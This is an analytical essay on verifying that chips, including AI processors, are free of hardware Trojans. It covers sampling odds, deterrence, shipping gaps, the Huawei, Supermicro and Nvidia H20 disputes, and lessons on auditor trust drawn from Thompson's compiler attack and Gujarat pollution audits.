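Sampling becomes impractical when only a few chips in a batch are altered. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on chips that check themselves for Trojans while running, calculates how much of a batch a laboratory must destroy for a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip. It gives 8% for 50 altered chips in 100,000, 58% for 5 in 10,000, and 99% for 1 in 10,000. The exact formula gives about 9% and 60% for the first two cases.

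Even 300 chips may be too many to inspect. At the speed of the 28-nanometre trial by Puschner and colleagues, one microscope would need more than three years to inspect a large processor, so 300 processors would take about 1,000 years of microscope time.

### A change in every chip, or in a few

A tiny sample is enough if the attacker changes the production mask, because every chip printed with that mask contains the change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors check the design on a small number of randomly selected chips. This would work well against this attack if the inspectors can recognise the change.

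A mask for small chips holds several copies of the design, and an attacker could alter only some of them. If one copy in ten is altered, only a tenth of the chips are affected, and the laboratory must inspect 29 chips for a 95% chance of detection, which is still manageable. The largest AI processors take up nearly the whole mask, so an attacker can't alter only some copies.

To target one customer or alter only a few chips, an attacker needs a duplicate of each affected mask. Using the duplicates for only some wafers leaves traces in the lot records. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* predicts that a foundry would do this only if the gain exceeded the cost of the extra masks. The foundry wouldn't need to track the altered chips, because the attack could later begin in all of them without anyone triggering each one.

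An attacker's smallest practical run is probably a single wafer, which holds roughly 60 large processors. If all 60 went into a batch of 10,000, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 84% of the time. The attacker could lower that chance by destroying most of the 60, but would then have to explain the missing processors.

It may be easier to replace or modify finished parts. Huang describes a case in *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a conference talk he prepared with Sean Cross and Tom Marble. He had 1,000 robot controller boards made, and about 3% failed their tests. On the failed boards, someone had removed the letters "ES", for "engineering sample", from a programmable chip. The mark meant that the chip was not qualified for regular production. Huang attributes this to a dealer mixing such chips into the supply to increase profits.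 He found them because every board was tested, whereas a random sample of ten boards would have had only about a 26% chance of including one.

An attacker can use an everyday manufacturing technique to hide a second chip inside the package of a genuine one. Huang found a used machine for attaching the connecting wires for $7,000. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) cites his estimates that an implant connected by wires would cost tens of thousands of dollars in total, and one hidden beneath a chip soldered directly to the board would cost hundreds of thousands. The original silicon still matches its layout, so a laboratory that examines only that silicon will find nothing wrong.

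A laboratory can find changes to the production masks by inspecting one or two chips, so Huang is too quick to dismiss sampling as a defence against such changes. He concludes that buyers must verify every piece of hardware, just as they check the signature on every program they download. He is right about targeted attacks, where a single bad server may be all the attacker needs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with hardware that can enforce agreed rules, and suggests thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. But the paper says an attacker might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful AI model, and the sample would include that device only 0.1% of the time. The proposal therefore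 also relies on other safeguards, such as continuous oversight of the factories.

### Would the risk of detection deter an attacker?

Sampling can also prevent attacks that it would probably miss, if the penalty is high enough. Let R be the attacker's gain if nobody notices, C the penalty if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. The average return is (1 − p)R − pC, so the attack doesn't pay when

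pC > (1 − p)R.

The penalty needs to be about 5% of the gain at p = 0.95, but about 32 times the gain at p = 0.03. For an attack worth $10 million, those penalties are roughly $530,000 and $323 million.

The attacker also influences p by choosing how many chips to alter. Someone who steals from bank customers earns more with each altered card but is more likely to be caught. A spy who needs access to one data centre gains little from altering more chips, so the same inspection programme may deter the thief but not the spy. Both are more likely to be caught if they tamper with more batches. If the chance of detection is 3% per batch, an attacker who tampers with 23 batches has about an even chance of being caught.

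*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar calculation to study which Trojans a buyer should test for. The manufacturer inserts one of several types, and the buyer can test for only some of them. If the buyer tests for the right type, the manufacturer pays a fine, which represents legal consequences, a lost contract and a damaged reputation. Otherwise, the manufacturer's gain equals the damage to the buyer. For example, if the buyer tests for three of ten equally harmful types, a manufacturer choosing at random has a 30% chance of being caught, and the fine would have to exceed about 2.3 times the damage to make the attack unprofitable.

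In this model, though, the manufacturer always inserts a Trojan, so the model is more useful for choosing tests than for predicting whether anyone would attack. Saad and colleagues also consider that people misjudge probabilities. A 3% risk may therefore deter some attackers more than it would if they judged it accurately, and others less.

A commercial foundry could conceivably face a penalty of 32 times its gain, because it could lose most of its customers. It is less clear that a state would. Investigators may be able to trace an altered chip to a factory, but they can seldom tell who ordered the change, and a government can blame a rogue engineer. The victim may keep quiet to avoid revealing which systems used the chip. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. But a government whose economy depends on chip exports would suffer along with its foundry.

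*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* focuses on detection and assumes that retaliation can deter any attack that inspectors can detect. That assumption seems optimistic for a single, deniable operation by a major power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers smuggling rather than tampering, sets a more modest goal. It wants inspections to be likely enough to detect evasion that they at least impose substantial costs or friction on anyone attempting it. Sampling could meet this standard even against a state, because it forces the attacker to alter fewer chips and put more effort into each.

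### Who chooses the chips?

All these probabilities assume a random draw. If the foundry chooses the sample and knows which chips it altered, it can leave them out, and the chance of detection is zero. The auditor should therefore choose the chips from a list of serial numbers that the foundry can no longer change. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same principle to computing records by having the operator commit to them before the checker draws a random sample.

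A sample chosen for convenience can also be much less likely to include an altered chip. Suppose the 10,000 chips come from 100 wafers of 100 chips each, and the attacker has altered every chip on one wafer. Drawing 300 chips at random from the whole batch gives a 95% chance of including an altered one. Taking three whole wafers also yields 300 chips, but gives only a 3% chance. Taking one chip from every wafer guarantees an altered chip and destroys only 100 chips. An auditor with access to wafer records can therefore learn much more from each chip destroyed, as long as the records have not been falsified.

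The list must also cover every chip the buyer will receive. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, where they failed to detect a secret weapons programme partly because they relied on routine inspections of facilities, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Serial numbers alone don't solve this problem for chips, because it may be possible to forge them.

A foundry could also show an auditor a genuine batch and ship a different one. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports on a similar alleged deception, in which an American indictment accuses three people of smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China and using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. The allegations concern smuggling, not altered chips.

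### Between the check and the buyer

Programmers call the gap between checking something and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. For example, an attacker might change a downloaded program on disk after a user checks it but before the computer loads it into memory. Huang thinks the whole hardware supply chain has this problem. In *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (Huang, 2020), he describes the place where someone verifies hardware as "physically distant and administratively distinct" from the place where someone uses it.

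He thinks the distance matters more than the delay. His blog post *Supply Chain Security Talk* compares sending a product by courier, after checking its design and securing the assembly line, to sending a carefully checked program unprotected over the internet. His conference talk cites documented cases in which the NSA intercepted Cisco equipment in transit and added implants.

An attacker on the delivery route has fewer options than one at the foundry. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, nobody can insert a Trojan into a chip's own circuitry once the chip is fabricated and packaged. The attacker can still replace the whole chip or add something around it. If the laboratory takes its sample at the foundry, before packaging, its inspection can't show whether either of these happened later.

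The simplest remedy for a large buyer is to sample the packaged chips in its own warehouse after delivery. The result covers tampering at every earlier stage if the laboratory also examines the packages, but the buyer learns of a problem only after the chips have arrived. Someone buying a single chip can't do this, since the inspection would destroy it. A buyer could also shorten the chips' journey. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *36C3*, an article about Huang's talk, suggested collecting chips directly from the manufacturer, but added that the buyer would still have to trust employees and watch the box.

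Seals help if the chips have to travel after the check. A good seal shows that someone opened the box, provided that the recipient knows what the intact seal looked like and examines it carefully. The auditor could photograph a seal with a random pattern and send the picture separately, so that a thief couldn't simply substitute another seal. But a seal doesn't show what was in the box when the auditor closed it, and some people can remove tamper stickers without leaving a trace. Huang's essay on bunnie studios proposes that owners inspect a device themselves, load their own keys and only then seal it. The seal then protects a device that its owner has already checked at the place of use.

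A device fingerprint addresses substitution more directly. Some chips contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose responses depend on tiny random manufacturing differences. An auditor records a chip's responses to some inputs at the factory, and the buyer later sends the chip the same inputs. If the responses match, the buyer probably has the same chip. Recording the fingerprints of the whole batch before drawing the sample would also make it harder for the foundry to swap chips afterwards.

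A chip altered before the auditor recorded its fingerprint will pass every later comparison. A genuine chip with an implant in its package may also pass, because the original circuit still gives the expected responses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore doesn't rely solely on fingerprints, seals or signing keys to protect against counterfeits and tampering.

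## What happened when suppliers under suspicion were examined?

Even if an inspection answers the technical question, a supplier under suspicion still has to persuade its accusers. In three well-known disputes, the suppliers gave outsiders very different amounts of access. Huawei let British examiners read its source code for years. Supermicro, an American server maker, hired a firm to test its circuit boards. Nvidia publicly denied a Chinese regulator's accusation. None of the three disputes has led to a publicly confirmed Trojan in a chip, and the Huawei case mostly concerned software.

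### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

British phone and internet companies used a lot of Huawei equipment, and officials worried that the Chinese state might use it to spy on networks or shut them down. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an arrangement with the British government. The most detailed public account of the centre's work is the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.

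Huawei owned the centre, but its 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. From 2014, an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and their fifth audit raised no major concerns. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

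The examiners could not establish whether the code they read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and software tools then build it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. HCSEC wanted to do its own build of each product from the source code and check that the result was equivalent to the version Huawei released.

The board overseeing Huawei's Cyber Security Evaluation Centre concluded in its first three annual reports that any risks to national security "had been mitigated", according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. Its fourth, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* (2018), offered "only limited assurance", partly because the examiners couldn't trace the source code through to the finished product. They could then repeatably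 build one of four pilot products. A year later, no British operator had been able to install the version built this way, because it depended on other software versions that their networks couldn't accommodate.

The 2019 report attributes the problem to Huawei's software build process. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of date, and some could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. HCSEC could not recreate many of these conditions in Banbury, and it agreed with the NCSC that Huawei should redesign the process from scratch.

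The access still let examiners find 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software for one mobile base station. The copies came from four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating to 2006. Elsewhere, programmers had redefined the name of a safe memory function so that it called an unsafe one, which would have misled anyone who checked the code by looking for the safe name.

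In one of the most useful checks, in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described how it managed software components and presented some evidence that its staff followed the procedure. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL and had engineers search the live development database for it. They found that Huawei's products were allowed to use an unmanageable number of versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. It mattered that the NCSC picked the component, just as it matters that the examiner picks which chips to sample.

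### Who changed their mind about Huawei?

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Four days after the report came out, Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's equipment. The law firm Skadden (2019) thought the same report strengthened the concerns American officials had raised.

Huawei's reading goes too far. The NCSC's opinion covered only the defects it had found, and the board said that the products as delivered had "no end-to-end integrity". A binary could therefore have contained a backdoor that wasn't in the source code HCSEC read. Skadden's reading is more reasonable, since badly written software is easier for anyone to attack, including the Chinese state. But the report was not evidence that China had planted anything.

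The findings changed some of the board's conclusions, and Huawei's position shifted too. In 2016 Huawei had rejected an HCSEC report describing many of the same problems, but by early 2019 it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. Progress was slow, and the board's next report, in 2020, left the level of assurance unchanged, although Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* noted that it considered the risks manageable. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on matching source code to binaries, but no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

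In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It said that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and that it could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future equipment. It did not say that HCSEC had found a backdoor. HCSEC had spent ten years examining Huawei's existing products, but that work could not show whether products with different chips would be secure.

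### What carries over from software to chips

RTL plays much the same role for a chip as source code does for a program. Reviewers can study it thoroughly and still learn little about the finished chip if nobody can show that the chip matches it. Showing this is harder for a chip than for software. HCSEC could copy and compare Huawei's binaries as often as it liked, but a foundry makes each chip separately, and an examiner may have to destroy one to compare it with the layout.

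HCSEC's experience also suggests that repeating a foundry's mask data preparation, which could expose a swapped layout file, may be difficult in practice. The check works only if the foundry has kept the exact software, settings and input files, and if the same input always gives the same output. Even a willing supplier may be unable to meet these conditions. Foundries probably keep better records than Huawei's programmers did, because an uncontrolled change can ruin a whole batch of wafers, but an auditor should test those records before relying on them.

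Problems found in a chip are also harder to fix. As a last resort, the NCSC could have told Huawei how to repair equipment already installed in Britain, although some repairs would have required new hardware. A finished chip with an altered circuit usually has to be replaced.

### The alleged implants on Supermicro's boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to Supermicro's motherboards, the main circuit boards of its servers, at subcontractors' factories in China. Kahan (2026) recalls in *What Is Nvidia Not Telling?*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, that the implants supposedly let outsiders into the servers without the owners knowing. Bloomberg relied mostly on anonymous sources and said that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

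This kind of implant should be much easier to find than a foundry Trojan. It is a separate part on a circuit board, so an examiner can look for it by eye or with an ordinary X-ray machine and compare the board with its design files. The board's original chips may all be genuine even when an implant is present.

Supermicro and its customers Apple and Amazon denied the story, and both customers said they had found no such chips. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies. The denials were unusually specific, and publicly traded companies risk legal trouble if they mislead investors.

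Supermicro also hired an outside investigations firm, which press reports identified as Nardello & Co. In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that the firm had tested a representative sample of motherboards. The sample included the type pictured in the article, boards bought by companies the article named, and more recent boards. The firm found no evidence of malicious hardware. According to the press reports, the firm also examined design files and software and found no unauthorised parts or outgoing signals.

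Supermicro's letter did not give the number of boards tested or explain how they were chosen, which makes the result hard to interpret. Bloomberg described an operation against selected customers, so testing a handful of boards was not enough, as it would have been if every board of the pictured type had an implant. If, for illustration, one board in 1,000 had an implant, a random sample of 50 would have had about a 5% chance of including one. The tests of recent boards were also weak evidence about servers that, according to Bloomberg, had been compromised by 2015.

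Bloomberg did not withdraw the story. In February 2021 it published a longer one, which alleged that American investigators had known about tampering with Supermicro products for years. Some people now said on the record that officials had warned them about added chips, but they were not describing boards they had examined themselves. Other parts of the story concerned altered software, which Nardello's tests for extra hardware might not have caught. Supermicro also rejected the new allegations.

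Nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board, and one would have done far more to settle the matter than any number of clean boards. Supermicro's servers are common, and security researchers had good reason to look for an implant after 2018. The lack of a confirmed example is therefore strong evidence against widespread tampering, but much weaker evidence against a small operation whose victims, or their governments, kept the boards.

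### China's accusation against Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company's executives. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the H20 had built-in tracking and remote-shutdown technology that gave it a backdoor vulnerability.

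Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives the regulator's notice in English. The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

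The concern about tracking had some basis. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require location checks. TechSpot reported that Foster believed much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and that independent experts had confirmed this to Reuters. But a proposal to use a chip's existing features for tracking is not evidence that the H20 was secretly doing so.

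Nvidia responded with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its GPUs (processors used for graphics and AI) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It also urged American policymakers to drop such ideas, which it called a "gift" to hackers, according to the Taipei Times (2025). People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, had already demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Nvidia's denial evidently did not provide them, since a social media account linked to the Chinese state later implied again that the H20 contained backdoors, Notebookcheck reported.

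As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an independent examination of the H20, or of an offer to allow one. The regulator may have received documents or tested chips privately, but it does not seem to have published any technical findings.

An examination would have been difficult to arrange. China was accusing the chip's designer, and a backdoor added by Nvidia would also appear in Nvidia's own layout, so comparing the chip with that layout would not have revealed it. Examiners would have needed the RTL (the code that describes the chip's logic) and the software built into the chip, and Nvidia had a commercial reason not to give these to a state that supports competing chip makers. Without them, the regulator could still have monitored an H20's network traffic, which might have revealed a chip that was reporting its location, but not a shutdown circuit that had not been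 triggered.

### A tracking feature is not necessarily a Trojan

A location check can work without any secret circuit. TechSpot describes a check in which a chip exchanges messages with a remote server over a secure channel and the server measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, which is often enough to identify the country.

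Nvidia has since developed such a tool, which it calls Fleet Intelligence. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (December 2025) described it as software that customers could choose to install and that used security features already in the GPUs.

If a law required every exported GPU to report its location at startup, the circuit that did so would be a Trojan only if it were hidden from customers. Customers who had been told about it might still object and be unable to switch it off. Remote shutdown is a separate capability, because knowing where a chip is doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. The Chinese accusation combined location tracking with remote shutdown, and people have often taken evidence for one as evidence for the other.

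According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm his account. In March, Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

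According to the subheading of Kahan's article, Nvidia admitted it could track its chips. Foster said only that Nvidia could implement the tracking his bill would require. He did not say that it was already tracking every chip, let alone that the H20 contained a hidden function. As a sponsor of the bill, he has an interest in showing that it is workable, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had already announced a tool that could locate chips.

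On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPU capacity. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and let customers verify the identity and location of their products for American government audits. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in a written statement that the company had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling.

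These announcements do not contradict Nvidia's 2025 denial, which was about backdoors and kill switches, not software that customers know about. But they are unlikely to reassure Beijing. A Chinese buyer who worried in 2025 that Washington would get location checks into Nvidia's products can now point out that some customers have to use them.

### Did access settle the disputes?

| | Huawei | Supermicro | Nvidia H20 |
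|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Years of access to source code and products, and some to live development records | A sample of motherboards and reportedly design files and software | No independent examination on the public record |
| Facts revealed | Hundreds of vulnerabilities, and no reliable link between source code and product | No malicious hardware found on the boards tested | None about hidden functions |
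| Dispute settled? | No | No | No |

Examiners who were given access learned many facts about Huawei and a few about Supermicro, but their findings didn't settle either dispute. One reason is that the two sides never publicly agreed in advance on what result would settle the matter. Supermicro could present clean boards as proof of innocence, and Bloomberg could reply that the altered boards were elsewhere. Nvidia's accusers demanded "convincing" proof but didn't specify what evidence they would accept.

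Some of the suspicion was also about the future. If a government fears what Huawei might do under pressure from Beijing, or Nvidia under pressure from Washington, examining a current product will not reassure it for long, because the supplier can later send a software update or change the next generation of chips.

The access was still useful. British operators learned about hundreds of problems they could fix or work around, and the NCSC regarded the discovery of Huawei's defects as a sign that the arrangement was working. These three well-known disputes also probably make examinations look less persuasive than they usually are, because neither side has much reason to publicise an examination that quickly satisfies a worried customer.

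## Whom does the buyer trust once an auditor has been inside?

In 2018 Supermicro's customers learned that an outside firm had found no malicious hardware on the company's motherboards. They had not seen the boards or watched the tests, so they had to decide how far to believe the firm. Every reader of an audit report is in this position, which suggests an argument that an audit doesn't remove the need for trust but only moves it:

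1. The buyer did not make the observations in the report.
2. The report is evidence only if the auditor was competent, honest and well equipped, and saw the real process.
3. The buyer cannot check any of this by means of the same audit.
4. The buyer therefore now relies on the auditor, as well as on everyone whose work the audit did not cover.

### Does an audit only move trust?

Buyers can sometimes repeat part of an auditor's work. If a laboratory hands over its raw images, someone else can redo the comparison with the layout. Dorschel's team did this with the images from the Bochum trial and found three changes that the original software had missed. But an image file doesn't prove which chip was under the microscope, so the buyer still has to trust the laboratory about that.

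An audit report can be evidence even if the auditor lacks some of these qualities, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a batch contains altered chips. If the auditor passes every genuine batch but also 10% of altered ones, a pass reduces the buyer's estimate to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the auditor is corrupt and would pass anything. The chance that an altered batch passes rises to 28%, and the buyer's estimate after a pass is about 0.28%. The risk of corruption makes the pass weaker evidence, but the estimate is still well below the original 1%.

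The 20% has to be the chance of corruption when there is something to hide. An attacker has no reason to bribe the auditor of a clean batch, so a laboratory's good record on clean batches is little evidence of what it would do with an altered one. Even an honest, skilled auditor doesn't help if the foundry shows the auditor one batch and ships another.

An audit can't show that its own auditor is trustworthy, but someone else can examine the auditor, as Ernst & Young did at Huawei's evaluation centre. The public then had to trust Ernst & Young too, and its audit covered the centre's independence, not its engineers' skill at finding flaws.

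For the steps it covers, an audit reduces the buyer's reliance on the foundry's honesty rather than just moving that trust to the auditor. Before the audit, a dishonest foundry could cheat the buyer on its own. Afterwards, it can do so in those steps only if the auditor is corrupt, careless or deceived. A buyer whose auditor watched only the production line still relies on the designer, the packaging company and whoever loaded the keys. The audit also creates some new risks. The auditor might leak the design or falsely accuse the foundry, and the buyer might drop other checks after a reassuring report.

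### Who checks the microscope?

Even an honest auditor depends on tools that other people made. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the classic account of this problem in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, described an attack through a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run:

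1. Thompson changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates Unix's login program, it adds a second password that he knows. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the change.
2. He adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself.
3. He translates this source code once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source.

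From then on, the compiler reinserts the changes whenever someone rebuilds it, and the login program accepts Thompson's password with "no trace in source anywhere." Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that he could have chosen another tool, or even a processor's microcode, and that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels.

A laboratory that inspects chips has the same problem. An attacker who controlled the software that compares the pictures with the layout could make it ignore one location on one chip. The laboratory could examine the software, but it would use another computer whose chips were made by someone else, possibly at the foundry under suspicion.

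Thompson's argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that every tool is equally doubtful. A tampered tool has to recognise its target. Someone who wants to hide a Trojan from a laboratory must know which laboratory will inspect the chip and get into its systems beforehand. The buyer can make this harder by choosing the laboratory late and having a second one analyse the images with unrelated software.

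Programmers have a similar countermeasure to Thompson's attack. An annotation to an online copy of Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* traces it to a doctoral dissertation. They translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to translate the same source code again. If the build process is reproducible, this should give an exact copy of the suspect compiler, and any difference needs an explanation. The second compiler can itself have been tampered with, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. But two microscopes never produce identical pictures, so two laboratories can compare only their findings, and a difference may come from dirt rather than tampering.

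### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

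Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

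The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
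- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also had readings repeated at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors, without telling those auditors that this might happen. This let them compare both groups with independent measurements.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
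|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the table shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

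Plants under the reformed system then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

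Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate the effects of each. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditors a choice. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

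### How far does this carry over to chips?

Of the Gujarat findings, the one about money probably applies best to chips. Under Common Criteria the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, much as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. That doesn't mean 29% of chip evaluations are false, since a government body reviews each one and a laboratory has more to lose than Gujarat's auditors had. But qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not keep those auditors honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, also warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

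Auditors can favour a client without being corrupt. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese describe experiments in which auditors leaned towards a client's view even when the client was imaginary. In one experiment, auditors who had to explain their reasoning to a board became more biased. Giles and Coglianese also studied 95 carbon-offset projects known to have seriously overstated their benefits, and found that about two thirds of the auditors currently registered with Verra, the largest offset registry, had audited at least one of them.

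Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers picked these 95 projects, out of 2,485, because they already knew that the projects had overstated their credits. This is a good reason not to calculate a failure rate from the sample, as Coglianese also says. The sample is still evidence against the idea that one or two bad firms were responsible.

Gujarat's repeat readings are much harder to copy for chips. An engineering college could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but delayering destroys the chip, so nobody can repeat the measurement on it. Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down and more than 30 audit firms to draw from each year. A buyer may have no such power over a foundry in another country, and probably few laboratories can inspect an advanced chip. Assigning laboratories at random achieves little if only two are on the list and both depend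 on the same foundry for work.

Another difference is that violations were common in Gujarat, whereas tampered chips are presumably rare. At plants under the old system, repeat readings found about 44% of pollution levels above the limit. If someone rechecked a fifth of all readings, an auditor who reported every one as compliant without measuring anything would be caught after about 11 readings on average. If one batch of chips in 1,000 had been altered, a laboratory that passed every batch without examining it would be caught only after about 5,000 audits on average, at the same rate of rechecking.

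The remedy is to plant some violations, so that every inspection also tests the laboratory. Flashbots suggests slipping chips that should fail into the inspection process and committing to their identities beforehand, so that everyone can later confirm they were planted. A buyer who sends the laboratory a layout can do this more cheaply by changing a few cells in that copy, as Moos did in the Bochum trial.

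Planted differences expose a lazy laboratory more reliably than one colluding with the foundry. The foundry has the real layout, so a colluding laboratory could compare it with the file the buyer supplied, report the planted differences and keep quiet about a genuine one.

### When do more auditors help?

The best reply to the trust argument is that the auditor may have different interests from the foundry. A foundry wants to keep its customers, and a laboratory working for the buyer wants to find problems. If an attack succeeds only when both fail, the buyer is better off than when relying on either alone. More auditors should help further, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

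Suppose each of three auditors has a 10% chance of missing an altered chip. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But perhaps half of that 10% comes from a shared cause, such as two kinds of gate that look identical to every laboratory, or a foundry that deceives all its visitors in the same way. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula for this from reliability engineering and apply it to audits of AI agents. If g is the chance of the shared cause, and q is each auditor's chance of failing when the shared cause is absent, then k auditors all fail with probability

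g + (1 − g)q^k.

Here g is 5%. Each auditor's total must still come to 10%, so q = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. With three auditors, the result is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

This is about 50 times the figure for independent auditors. The table shows the chance that every auditor misses the chip, by number of auditors.

| Auditors | Failures independent | A tenth of each auditor's failures from a shared cause | Half from a shared cause |
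|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 1.00% | 5.00% |

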